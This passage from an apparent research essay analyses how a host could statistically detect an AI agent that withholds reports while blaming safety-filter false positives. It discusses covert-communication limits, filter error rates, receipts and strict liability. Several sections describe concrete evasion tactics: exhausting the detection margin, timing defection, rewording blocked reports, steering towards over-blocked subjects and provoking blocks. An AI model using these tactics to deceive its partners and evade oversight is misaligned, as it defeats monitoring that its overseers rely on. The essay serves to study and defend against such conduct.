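An agent that fills the margin will still be detected about half the time, when its count lands above the cut-off. To keep its risk of detection at 10%, twice that of an honest bank, it could withhold only two or three of 1,000 reports, or 25 of 100,000. If it withholds reports at random, no other test of the same record does better than counting failures, because the host can learn nothing more from the order of the failures.

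#### The same limit in secret communication

Engineers have proved a similar limit for hidden messages. In the standard problem, Alice sends a message to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, tries to work out whether she is sending anything. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a radio channel and stay hidden. If she sends more than that, then as n grows either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) describes this as a capacity of zero, because the number of hidden bits per channel use approaches zero as n grows.

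*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains the reason in much the same way as the margin above. The total power of the noise varies from one long observation to the next by an amount proportional to √n, and Alice's signal has to fit within that variation. In one of the paper's schemes, Alice chooses when to transmit by tossing a biased coin whose chance of heads is proportional to 1/√n. The deliberate rates in the table fall the same way, by a factor of ten when the number of reports rises a hundredfold.

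*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studies the closest match to missing reports, a channel that carries only zeros and ones, some of which are flipped by noise. The √n limit holds there too, but it depends on Willie knowing how noisy his channel is. If everyone knows only a range for the noise, Che and colleagues show that the hidden message can grow in proportion to n, so the host's protection depends heavily on knowing ε.

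The comparison is inexact in two ways. Alice needs Bob to understand her, while the bank gains from a withheld report even if nobody decodes anything. The engineers also set a stricter standard for hiding, requiring the warden's false-alarm and missed-detection rates to add up to nearly 1, as they would if he guessed. For an agent that fills the margin, the two rates add up to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so the host does much better than guessing.

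#### Ways around the limit

The √n limit assumes that the agent withholds reports regardless of what the filter actually blocks. But the bank's software receives a marker for each block, so the agent can keep a tally. If it knows that the host will count failures over exactly 1,000 mornings, it can behave well until the last few weeks, see how much of the margin is left, and use it up. It would withhold about 11 reports on average and run no more risk than an honest bank. A cumulative-sum test run alongside the count would usually catch this, because five missing reports in quick succession are enough to trigger it. The host could also keep the end date secret.

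An agent that can prevent blocks can hide many more failures. It can reword each blocked report until it passes the filter, then deliberately withhold an equal number of other reports. The host still misses the 5% of reports it expects to miss, so no count will ever show an excess. Bash and colleagues note a similar exception for messages hidden in files such as images, where the sender replaces part of the original material instead of adding to it and can sometimes hide an amount proportional to n. On a radio channel, Alice could do this only if she controlled Willie's noise. A bank's agent that can reword reports until they pass does control the noise, so the false-positive rate that matters to the host is the one that remains after rewording.

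The agent also gains if the host doesn't know when to look. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014) shows that the hidden message can grow with √(n log T) when Alice might be transmitting in any one of T time slots. The host has the same problem if the bank cheats in only one of 12 periods of 1,000 reports. To keep its overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the host has to allow only about 0.4% in each period, which raises the margin in that period from 11 withheld reports to 18. The advantage stays small because it grows with the logarithm of the number of periods, so even with 1,000 periods the margin would be only 27.

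#### Small thefts of plutonium

The margin in nuclear accounting is less reassuring. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives a formula that inspectors have used for the smallest loss they could expect to detect: 3.29σA, where A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories and σ is the relative uncertainty of the measurements. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645 because the formula requires a 95% chance of detecting the loss as well as a 5% false-alarm rate. By the same standard, the smallest number of withheld reports the host could reliably detect is about 23 in 1,000.

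Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1990 that the smallest detectable loss at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan would be 246 kilograms of plutonium a year, assuming an uncertainty of 1%. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a loss of 8 kilograms. Lyman, a critic of the inspection system who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the problem remained in 2005.

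The detectable loss in this formula grows in proportion to A, not to √A. A badly calibrated instrument makes the same error with every batch, so more measurements don't average it out. An error in the host's estimate of ε would likewise persist in its count of missing reports. With a large enough sample, even a small error would lead the host to accuse an honest agent or miss deliberate defection.

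### Whether failures fall where cheating pays

The host can check which reports are missing as well as how many. Ordinary filter errors are unrelated to what the bank would gain from them, so if the missing reports were mostly the awkward ones, that would be evidence that the agent was withholding them deliberately.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are especially awkward for the bank, and that the filter blocks 5% of them, the same rate as for the rest. A bank that withholds 11 reports, its full margin, has an even chance of passing a test of the total. If all 11 are awkward ones, about 16 of the 100 awkward reports will be missing, compared with the 5 expected from the filter alone. A separate test of those 100 reports, with a cut-off of 10, would catch the bank about 97% of the time.

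The difficulty is that awkward reports may also look more dangerous to the filter. If they contain hostile code and the filter blocks 20% of them, an honest bank would lose 20 of the 100, and the test would wrongly accuse it. The host can allow for this by using a separate error rate for each kind of report and combining the results in one score:

Z = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − εᵢ) / √[Σ wᵢ²εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is 1 if report i is missing and 0 if it arrived, εᵢ is the filter's false-positive rate for reports of that kind, and wᵢ is a weight that rises with what the bank would gain by withholding the report. For an honest bank, Z averages zero, and a value above 1.645 triggers an alarm at the 5% level. With a 20% error rate on the awkward reports, the host would still catch the bank in the example about 79% of the time by testing only those mornings.

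In practice, the host never sees the contents of a missing report, so it can't use them to look up the right εᵢ or wᵢ. It needs some other sign that is available every morning, whether or not the report arrives. It might use the attacks it saw on its own network the same day, or a breach that the bank later had to disclose to its regulator. If these are poor guides to what the report contained, the test loses much of its power.

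The host should also be careful about assuming which stakes tempt an AI agent. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had language models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the stakes fell, while Mistral Large defected more as they rose. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern, and in Vietnamese it seems to have misread the smallest payoffs. These are older models, and the stakes changed between games, not from morning to morning within a relationship. Still, a test that looks for failures only on high-stakes mornings could miss an agent that cheats when the stakes are low.

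Huynh and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a player's strategy from its moves. With 5% of moves altered at random, the best classifier was right about 94% of the time. But it chose among only four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. A hidden defector follows none of these, and with nine in ten of its reports arriving, the classifier would probably classify it as a player that always cooperates.

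An agent can defeat a test of this kind by withholding reports at random, so that its failures are no more related to the stakes than the filter's are, but the bank then gains much less. Suppose that withholding an ordinary report is worth 2 points and withholding an awkward one is worth 5. If the host checked only the total, the bank could use its whole margin on awkward reports and gain about 57 points over 1,000 mornings. If the host also tests the awkward mornings separately, the bank has a margin of only about 4 reports on those mornings, worth 18 points. It would do better to spread its 11 withheld reports at random over all the mornings, but would still gain only about 26 points. The second test therefore cuts the gain from cheating by more than half, even though it never raises an alarm.

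### Many agents, short records

Even a large excess of failures doesn't establish its cause. If 97 of 1,000 reports are missing when the filter should have blocked 50, chance is not a believable explanation, but the agent could be over-cautious or the filter stricter than expected. The count also doesn't show which of the 97 failures the agent chose. To go further, the host would need the filter's records or a rule that penalizes every failure.

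Lyman describes how long such questions can stay open in the nuclear industry. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai-mura in Japan couldn't account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. Its operator believed the powder had stuck to the equipment, but the measurements were too rough to rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. The operator finally shut the plant, spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and in late 1996 reported that less than 10 kilograms remained unexplained. At the British plant Thorp, in 2005, an unexplained shortfall was the first sign that a broken pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium.

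False alarms become a bigger problem when someone screens many agents at once. A test at the 5% significance level will flag about 50 of 1,000 honest agents. If 100 of the 1,000 agents are instead hidden defectors and the test has 80% power, it will flag about 80 defectors and 45 honest agents, so more than a third of the flagged agents will be innocent. If only 10 are defectors, it will flag about 8 of them and 50 honest agents.

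The platform could lower the false-alarm rate for each agent to 0.005%, which leaves about a 5% chance of flagging even one honest agent in 1,000, but it would then need about 530 mornings of data per agent instead of 164. Testing the flagged agents again on new data would require less data overall. Of 50 honest agents that fail the first test, only two or three would also fail the second, though about a third of the real defectors would pass one of the tests and go undetected.

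Many business relationships are too short for this kind of detection. In a month of 20 mornings, the host would need to see at least 4 missing reports before suspecting defection to keep the false-alarm rate under 5%, and a hidden defector would produce that many only about 12% of the time. An agent that changed partners every month could cheat each of them, and most of them would not have enough evidence to detect it.

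If 20 partners of the same bank pooled their records, they would have 400 observations after a month. If the bank were defecting and treated them all alike, a test of the combined count would catch it about 98% of the time. Operators who use copies of the same model could likewise pool their records to find out whether the model tends to withhold, even if no single copy has a long enough history.

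Pooling works less well against an agent that picks its victims. If the bank cheats only one partner in 20, the honest records of the other 19 hide the excess failures, so the partners should test each relationship separately as well as the total. The numbers also hold only if the filter decides separately on each report. If the bank sends one identical report to everyone through one filter, a single block causes 20 failures at once, and the pooled record contains little more information about the filter than one partner's record. In that case the partners can learn more by comparing who received the report. If 19 of them have received the morning's report and the host has not, a filter that checks the report only once can't be the reason.

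## How well the filter's error rate can be known

All these counts assume that the host knows the filter's false-positive rate exactly. In practice the host would need an estimate, and measured rates range from zero to more than a third, sometimes for the same filter under different settings.

### Rates in tests

Two papers tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) used it to check what AI agents were about to do, with two test sets. The first held 60 actions, some harmless and some forbidden. The second came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and included 97 harmless instructions.

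Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used the same classifier to filter the answers of eight small language models to harmful requests. The models answered either from memory, with a relevant web page pasted into the prompt, or after fetching the page themselves. A separate test ran the classifier on harmless requests together with the web pages they referred to.

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) built a system that checks each action an agent proposes before carrying it out, and gave it 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software and sending email.

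| Test | Harmless items | Wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Ray | Actions from the set of 60 | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, Ray | AgentDojo instructions | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3, Nawal and colleagues | Answers from memory | 7–9% |
| Llama Guard 3, Nawal and colleagues | Answers with a page pasted in | 14–18% |
| Llama Guard 3, Nawal and colleagues | Answers after fetching a page | 21–25% |
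| Llama Guard 3, Nawal and colleagues | Trivia questions with a page | 0 of 488 |
| Llama Guard 3, Nawal and colleagues | Requests to summarise a page that argues against a harmful act | 27.4% |
| PARALLAX, default setting | Legitimate actions | 0 of 50 |
| PARALLAX, strictest setting | Legitimate actions | 18 of 50 |

The rates for answers all come from conversations that began with a dangerous request, so they are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The summaries are closer to the bank's case, because the bank's report also describes an attack in order to help prevent one. Llama Guard never flagged the request to summarise when it saw only the request, but it flagged more than a quarter of the pairs when it also saw the page.

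PARALLAX's default and strictest settings differ in how they use a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack a model. Because the classifier often mistook ordinary actions for attacks, the default setting exempts seven kinds of action from it and has a language model judge them instead. The strictest setting exempts nothing. It stopped all 280 of Fokou's simulated attacks, compared with 277 under the default, but it also blocked 18 legitimate actions.

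Most of these samples are small. A filter that blocks none of 50 harmless actions could still have a true error rate of almost 6%, and Ray's 10% of 97 instructions is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 18%.

### Rates in use

Developers' figures for filters in use are often much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports refusal rates on real traffic of 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system and 0.05% for the newer one. Both systems cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the rates include both correct and mistaken refusals. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the newer system's false-positive rate for that traffic and those subjects is at most about 0.05%.

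The newest filters aren't necessarily the most accurate for users. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, than at any earlier launch. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, an early Anthropic figure showed that a classifier switched users to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

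A rate per session can't be used as ε, which is a rate per output. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, a filter that blocked at least one request in 5% of sessions would block about 0.26% of all requests. If blocks came in clusters, the same session rate could mean that a much larger share of requests was blocked. The session rate also includes correct blocks, not just errors.

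A filter's error rate differs between benchmarks and real traffic mainly because benchmarks include many hard cases, to separate good filters from bad ones, while most real requests are nowhere near the filter's threshold. Benchmark designers can count mistakes because the requests are labeled, but a developer watching real traffic sees only how often the filter blocks a request, unless someone reviews the blocked ones.

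A developer may also define errors differently from the host. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope the company set for it. Under that definition, blocking a harmless request that falls inside the scope is not a false positive, but the host would count it as one because a harmless report failed to arrive. A published false-positive rate could therefore be accurate by the developer's definition and still understate the errors that matter to the host.

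### Why one published number is the wrong baseline

Even an error rate based on the right definition would be an average across subject areas. In Ray's experiments, one filter blocked 35% of an agent's actions in tasks on a workplace chat service, 32% in banking, 3% in general office work and none in travel. These figures include correct blocks, but they show that a bank could learn little from an overall average about the error rate on its own reports.

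The threshold matters just as much. With one small language model as the judge, Ray cut wrongful blocks in the set of 60 actions from 58% to 9% by raising the target rate of missed violations from 10% to 30%.

The way text is presented to a filter also seems to affect how often the filter flags it. In one test by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard was given pages that argued against a harmful act, without a request, and flagged 18.8% of them. In another test, apparently on most of the same pages, it flagged 37%. Small choices in how the bank's software passes a report to the filter might therefore change the error rate substantially.

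The host also has to restart its estimate of the error rate whenever the developer retunes the filter. Within a few months, Fable 5's developer has changed the margin, the classifiers and the model that answers after a block, and earlier monitoring by Dai and colleagues found changes that companies had not announced. If the filter changed every three months, the host would have only about 60 mornings of data for each version, far fewer than the 164 it needs to catch the hidden defector even when it knows the rate.

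Errors cluster by user and by type of action as well as in time. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a research scientist who found that Fable 5 switched to another model on the first turn of nearly every session on his account. This is one person's complaint, but it shows that an honest user's failure rate can be far above average. In Fokou's test, 14 of the 18 wrongful blocks involved four types of action: writing files, deleting files, sending email and making web requests. An agent that exchanges reports by email would probably be wrongly blocked more often than one that mostly reads files.

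#### Steering towards blocked subjects

An agent can exploit this variation by steering its dealings towards subjects with many false positives. Suppose that a tenth of the bank's reports contain hostile code, and that the filter blocks 20% of these and 3.3% of the others, for an average of 5%. The bank's agent might then make the helpful-sounding proposal to include samples of such code in half of all reports. The filter would now block 11.7% of honest reports, more than the 9.75% that the host misses from the hidden defector.

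The bank gains from this even if its agent never withholds anything, because it scores 5 points instead of 3 whenever its own report is blocked and the host's arrives. This is close to a self-triggered block, but harder to object to, since the host agreed to the subject and may want the code.

Steering also makes later withholding harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 20%, an agent could withhold about 21 of 1,000 reports before its expected failures reached the host's cut-off, compared with 11 at 5%. The host would also have fewer comparable reports to estimate the rate from, so its estimate would be less precise.

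### What an uncertain baseline costs

Suppose the host knows only that ε lies between 4% and 6%. To avoid accusing an honest bank whose filter has a 6% error rate, it has to use 6% as its baseline. If the true rate is 5%, the agent can then add deliberate failures on 1% of all reports, or 100 in every 10,000, without exceeding the baseline, however long the host watches.

The next table adds the margin for chance, using the same 5% false-alarm rate as before.

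| Reports due | Hidden failures if the host knows ε is 5% | Hidden failures if it knows only that ε is 4–6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 139 |
| 100,000 | 113 | 1,124 |

A longer record doesn't remove the error, just as it doesn't with the badly calibrated instruments in plutonium accounting. The agent can always safely withhold at least about 1% of reports.

If the host ignores the uncertainty and assumes a 5% error rate, it risks accusing honest partners. If the filter's true rate were 6%, an honest bank would miss about 600 of 10,000 deliveries, while the host's cut-off would be about 536. The host would then have a more than 99% chance of accusing the bank. Over 1,000 deliveries, the chance would be roughly 40%.

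With one percentage point of uncertainty about the filter's error rate, the host would still catch an agent that withholds 5% of its reports, but it would need about 292 mornings instead of 164. If the host knew only that the filter blocked between 5% and 10% of honest reports, the agent's 9.75% failure rate would never be grounds for an accusation. The rates for Llama Guard alone vary by much more than this.

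#### How many test messages the host would need

The host could estimate ε by sending m harmless test messages through the filter and counting the blocks. About 1,800 tests would usually place a 5% rate within one percentage point. For a later record of n reports, the margin becomes

margin = 1.645√(nε(1 − ε)(1 + n/m))

The added factor, 1 + n/m, accounts for random variation in the tests. With n = 10,000 and ε = 5%, an agent could hide about 119 deliberate failures if the host had run 1,000 tests, 51 if it had run 10,000 and 38 if it had run 100,000. The host therefore gets little benefit from a long record unless the number of messages it has tested is at least the number of reports it expects. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the real reports in every way that affects the filter.

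### Ways to estimate the baseline

#### Matched harmless messages

To make such tests, the host could write harmless reports that match the bank's in subject, length and style. It would also have to match the surrounding conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes filters that judge a model's output together with the request that prompted it, because some outputs look harmless on their own. Whether the filter stops a report could therefore depend on the bank's instructions to its agent, which the host doesn't normally see.

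Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard stopped 86.1% of pairs that combined a harmful request with a relevant web page. When they kept the pages but replaced the harmful request with one for a neutral summary, it stopped 35%. A test that copied the bank's report but not its prompt could misestimate the filter's error rate by as much.

#### Replaying drafts

As in the experiment proposed earlier, the bank's agent could save a draft of each report. An auditor could then run the drafts through the same version of the filter and count the blocks. This tests the filter on the real subjects and wording. If the filter's decisions vary, the auditor can run every draft several times. That may be necessary for a filter like Fokou's, in which a language model made four of the 18 wrongful blocks. Fokou warns that these four might not recur in another run.

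The agent still writes the drafts, and if it fills some of them with unnecessary hostile code, the replay will give a high block rate and make the agent's failures look normal. The auditor also needs access to the old version of the filter, which the developer may have replaced.

Blocks also make the error rate harder to measure because they can change what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 pairs of tasks containing attacks, once with a filter and once without. For the weaker of two filters, 29 attacks succeeded only when it was off, and 22 succeeded only when it was on. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a blocked agent can clearly take a different route. An agent that rewords its reports or becomes more cautious after a block will send the filter different drafts from those collected without a filter. Auditors should therefore collect drafts while the filter is running.

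#### Other agents behind the same filter

The host could instead compare the bank with other banks that use the same filter. It would only need to know how many reports arrived, without reading anyone's drafts. But the other banks may write about different attacks, and a bank that writes about more dangerous subjects would look guilty.

If the comparison agents used a different model from the agent under investigation, that model's own caution or lack of caution would also distort the baseline. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to assess harmless biological sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. Some or all of these refusals may come from the models themselves rather than from a filter.

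Comparing copies of the same model removes that difference and can reveal a copy that behaves unusually badly, but it hides any tendency the copies share. If every copy withholds 5% of its reports, every bank has a failure rate of 9.75%, and the host will mistake this for the filter's error rate.

#### Human review of blocked messages

A developer could draw a random sample of blocked messages and have people decide which were harmless. Suppose a filter blocks 600 of 10,000 messages, and reviewers judge 160 of 200 sampled messages harmless. About 480 of the 600 blocks were mistakes, so the error rate for that period was between about 4.5% and 5.2%. Reviewing 200 blocked messages gives a more precise estimate than sending 1,800 test messages, because nearly all test messages pass and add little information.

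The measured error rate depends on the reviewers' judgment. Nawal and colleagues had two people rate 400 model outputs for harm, and the two raters agreed on 87% of the outputs. Reviewers would also usually count a block that the agent triggered itself as a filter error, because the blocked report was harmless. The blocked messages may also be confidential. A bank, for example, would hesitate to show strangers a description of how attackers got into its network.

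#### Learning from confirmed safe examples

Machine learning can reduce human review. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied monitors that raise an alarm when an agent's behavior seems unsafe. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in their four main tests were false.

This is a share of alarms, so it doesn't give ε. Suppose half of a monitor's alarms are false and it catches every harmful action. If one action in 100 is harmful, the monitor wrongly flags about 1% of the harmless ones. If half of all actions are harmful, it wrongly flags every harmless action.

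Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on confirmed examples of one kind and an unlabelled mixed collection. Here the confirmed examples were 40 safe runs per test that had not set off the monitor, and the mixed collection was the alarms. The method ranks the alarms so that people can review the most likely mistakes first. The main tests had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. On average, 22.7 of the first 27 alarms in the ranking were false. Ordering the alarms by the monitor's scores put only 12 false alarms in the first 27, about as many as a random order would.

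Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmed examples are unrepresentative, because the monitor accepted those runs, whereas the false alarms are safe runs that it rejected. Their method adjusts for this when ranking alarms, but they don't claim that it estimates the overall share of false alarms. An auditor can't get that share from the top of the ranking either, since about 84% of the first 27 alarms were false, compared with 47% of all 510. The ranking is useful for finding and releasing wrongly blocked reports, but a baseline still requires a random sample.

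### Who could publish a more useful rate

The filter's developer is best placed to publish an error rate for each kind of content. It knows which version was running, sees traffic from many customers and can pay reviewers. Anthropic already appears to compare false-positive rates across its categories. When a classifier stops a request before Claude has produced any output, Anthropic charges the customer only in the three categories where those rates are lowest, which don't include "cyber".

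A developer has reasons to keep detailed error rates private. Publishing them would show attackers which subjects the filter is lenient on and help them find wording that passes. High rates could also drive away customers who work on the affected subjects. A dishonest agent could use a precise public rate to work out how much it can withhold without raising suspicion, although it can already learn a lot by counting its own blocks. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify Fable 5's refusals and got no immediate answer.

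Customers could publish their own counts if they can see when the filter intervenes. Fable 5 was originally meant to give less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic apologised after protests and announced that it would visibly switch these requests to another model and give software calling the model a reason for each refusal. A bank could use these reasons to count its blocks by category, but the count would include correct blocks as well as mistakes, and a bank that wanted cover for its agent could exaggerate it. Alternatively, a developer could give the detailed rates to an independent auditor, which would tell the host only whether the bank's failures were within the expected range.

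## Checking the cause of a block, and charging for blocks whatever their cause

Even an auditor who knew the filter's exact error rate couldn't tell the host which missing reports the bank's agent chose to withhold. Using filter errors as cover depends on two conditions: the host can't see why a report is missing, and the bank gains by withholding it. The host can weaken the first condition by demanding evidence about the cause of each failure, or the second by charging the bank for every missing report, whatever the cause.

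### Cooperation when intentions are visible

Part of the case for revealing causes comes from the experiment with visible intentions mentioned earlier, which Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) describe in *It's the thought that counts*. As in the Nottingham games, the computer reversed one move in eight on average, except in a version without errors. The table shows how often players cooperated in the last four games of each session.

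| Version | Low returns to cooperation | High returns to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

When players could see their partners' intentions, cooperation returned to about the level without errors. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players responded to the intention in 82% of cases. They also used simpler strategies, and fewer of them waited for a second defection before punishing. Rand and colleagues infer that much of the patience people show in noisy games comes from trying to work out what a partner intended. A hidden defector can exploit that patience, and a host that could see what caused a block would have less need to be patient.

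At low returns, an estimated 15% of players still used a strategy that treated an accidental defection like a deliberate one.

Evidence about a filter would probably achieve less than this. In the experiment, the computer reported every intention truthfully and nobody could fake one. A filter's records show only what the filter did, and the host has to infer the intention from them.

### What each kind of evidence proves

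The easiest evidence to provide is a distinct error code. The bank's software already receives a marker when the filter blocks a report, and it could pass that marker on to the host. But because that software writes the message, it could also send the same code after deliberately withholding a report. The code is therefore no stronger evidence than a written excuse, except that it is a precise claim that someone can later check.

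A signature from the company that operates the filter would be harder to fake. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that ordinary records of what agents do are unreliable because the agent, or the company running it, produces them. In Figuera's alternative, Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with the time, a status of "success", "error" or "denied", and hashes of the content. (A hash is a short code computed from a text; altering the text changes the code.) The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log that makes later tampering visible.

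A filter's operator could issue such receipts for blocks, each proving that the filter stopped a particular text at a particular time. Figuera concedes that an agent that never calls a service leaves no receipt. That would be a serious gap if nobody knew when to expect a call, but the host knows a report is due every morning. If neither a report nor a receipt arrives, the agent probably withheld the report, unless something else in the bank's systems failed. The bank would have to forward its receipts to the host, but it would want to, since each one supports an innocent explanation.

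The signature helps only if the signer is independent of the bank. For companies that run their own filters, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the hardware sign instead. The company runs a public filter program in a sealed area of a cloud server, and the server signs a statement that identifies the program and includes a hash of the input and the reply. Anyone can check the statement without seeing the agent's instructions. The system proves that a reply went through the filter, and a modified version could also sign the filter's verdict.

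Jin and colleagues tried altering the filter's code, the signed statement and the reply, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. Running the agent and the filter in the sealed area took 25% to 38% longer, on a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one. The host would still have to trust the cloud company. It also couldn't tell whether the filter was right, because the hardware would sign the filter's mistakes too. When Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on a set of chat messages, only 59% of the messages it flagged as unsafe were unsafe.

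Replay can settle single cases as well as estimate the error rate. If the operator has issued a receipt, the auditor can use its hash to confirm that the bank has provided the text the filter stopped. The auditor can then run that text through the filter again and judge whether it was a complete and harmless report.

The host could also ask the bank to reword the report and send it again. An honest bank will usually try, while a dishonest one must either deliver the report and lose its gain or fail a second time. If rewording gets three quarters of honestly blocked reports through, an honest bank's failure rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. If a dishonest bank then withheld 5% of the reports it could deliver and ignored requests to resend them, the host could detect it in 88 mornings, instead of the 184 from the earlier exact calculation.

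Unlike the other methods, resending lets an agent practise evading the filter by rewording a text until it passes, and some blocked reports should stay blocked. A filter operator might therefore allow only one retry and keep both versions for review.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error code from the bank's software | The bank claims that a block occurred | Whether it did |
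| Receipt signed by an independent operator | The filter stopped a particular text | Whether the text was an honest report |
| Statement signed by hardware | Which filter ran and what it decided | Whether the decision was right |
| Replay by an auditor | Whether the text was harmless and the block repeats | Why the agent chose that wording |
| Rewording and resending | Whether the bank can deliver when asked | Why the first attempt failed |

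### When the agent provokes the block

A receipt proving that the filter fired doesn't help against a block the agent triggered on purpose, because the receipt is genuine. All five conditions for defecting under cover can still be met, since the host sees that a block occurred but not that the agent wanted it. Receipts may even encourage an agent that wants to keep cheating to provoke blocks, because simply withholding reports would now expose it.

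*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that hostile material can make the safety checks around an agent stall or deny legitimate activity. The attacker in the paper is an outsider. This also matters for fairness, because the bank's reports quote text written by criminals, who might cause a block that neither the bank nor its agent wanted.

To look for provoked blocks, an auditor can remove from the report whatever the host didn't need and run the rest through the filter. If the shorter version passes, the agent was at least careless in wording its report. One careless report is weak evidence of intent, but the evidence would be stronger if the agent were careless only on mornings when the bank had something to hide. The two companies could also agree on a fixed format for reports, with hostile code sent separately, so the agent would have less freedom to choose wording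 that triggers a block.

### What disclosure costs

The bank's reports reveal where its defences failed, and a replay shows them to another outsider. A hash avoids this disclosure but leaves the auditor no text to judge. As a compromise, the companies could keep a hash for every block and reveal only a random sample of the texts.

Like published error rates, detailed receipts would help people find wording that gets harmful text past the filter. The operator could leave out scores and explanations, delay the receipts, or send them only to an auditor, but each of these changes would make the receipts less useful to the host.

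The operator also has a stake in how blocks are classified. A developer that admits to many wrongful blocks may lose customers, so it has a reason to classify doubtful blocks as correct. A bank that operates its own filter has a reason to classify them as wrongful, because wrongful blocks excuse its missing reports. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The host could give them one by refusing to forgive a failure that has no receipt, since the bank would then want a provider that issues receipts.

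### Charging for every missing report

Under strict liability, the bank pays the same amount for every report that fails to arrive, and the host doesn't investigate why. Suppose the amount is 2 points and the host keeps cooperating. Withholding a report that the filter would have passed gains the bank 1.95 points on average, which is less than the payment, so the bank no longer profits from it. Nor does it profit from provoking a block or steering the exchange towards subjects with many false positives. The host doesn't need to know the filter's error rate, and the agent gains nothing by keeping its rate of deliberate defection low.

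An honest bank with a 5% filter would pay about 100 of the 2,950 points it earns over 1,000 mornings. If the host pays the bank under the same rule and its filter is equally good, the payments cancel out on average. Generous tit-for-tat also implicitly charges for every failure, but both companies lose points when it withholds cooperation. A payment only moves points from one company to the other.

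To deter the bank from withholding a report, the charge has to exceed what the bank gains by doing so, and the host may not know how much that is. In an earlier example, withholding an awkward report gained the bank 5 points. A charge of 2 points wouldn't deter that. A charge above 5 would, but an honest bank would then lose more than 250 points per 1,000 mornings.

A charge for missing reports also makes poor reports more attractive, because the agent could avoid the charge by sending something every morning and leaving out the awkward parts. Even an honest agent might stop including hostile code because it sets off the filter, although that code may be what the host needs most. Strict liability therefore works best when the host can easily tell whether a report is complete.

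Finally, the bank, not its agent, pays the charge, so the charge changes the agent's behaviour only if the bank's losses affect the agent's instructions or training. A bank that never connected the payments with its agent would keep paying.

### Punishing a partner believed to be honest

If no contract can enforce a payment, the host can punish only by withholding its own reports. It must then be willing to punish a bank it believes is honest. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains how that can be rational.

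They model a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that a firm cheated by producing more than its share, or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

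In equilibrium, this threat keeps every firm from cheating. Every price war therefore results from weak demand, and all the firms know it. They still fight the price war because if they ignored low prices, each firm would have a reason to overproduce. While the others are competing, no firm can earn more by restricting its output alone.

The host could be in the same position after an unusually long list of missing reports from a trustworthy bank. An AI agent that judged each case on its merits might well forgive the bank, because the evidence would favour innocence. If the bank foresaw this, the threat would no longer deter it. The host could prevent the problem by setting the rule in advance and not letting its agent make exceptions. It does have one advantage over the cartel, because it knows whose report is missing, whereas the cartel's firms can't tell whom to blame and so all suffer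 together.

### Reviewing a long record

The host can punish honest partners less often by judging many mornings together. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, worked out the theory for an employer who sees whether each task succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays a constant wage for R tasks and then counts the successes. If a worker who makes the agreed effort succeeds with probability a, the expected number is Ra. The worker passes the review with at least

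Ra − B

successes, where B is a margin for bad luck. After a failed review, both sides pursue their short-term interests for M periods, and then a new review begins.

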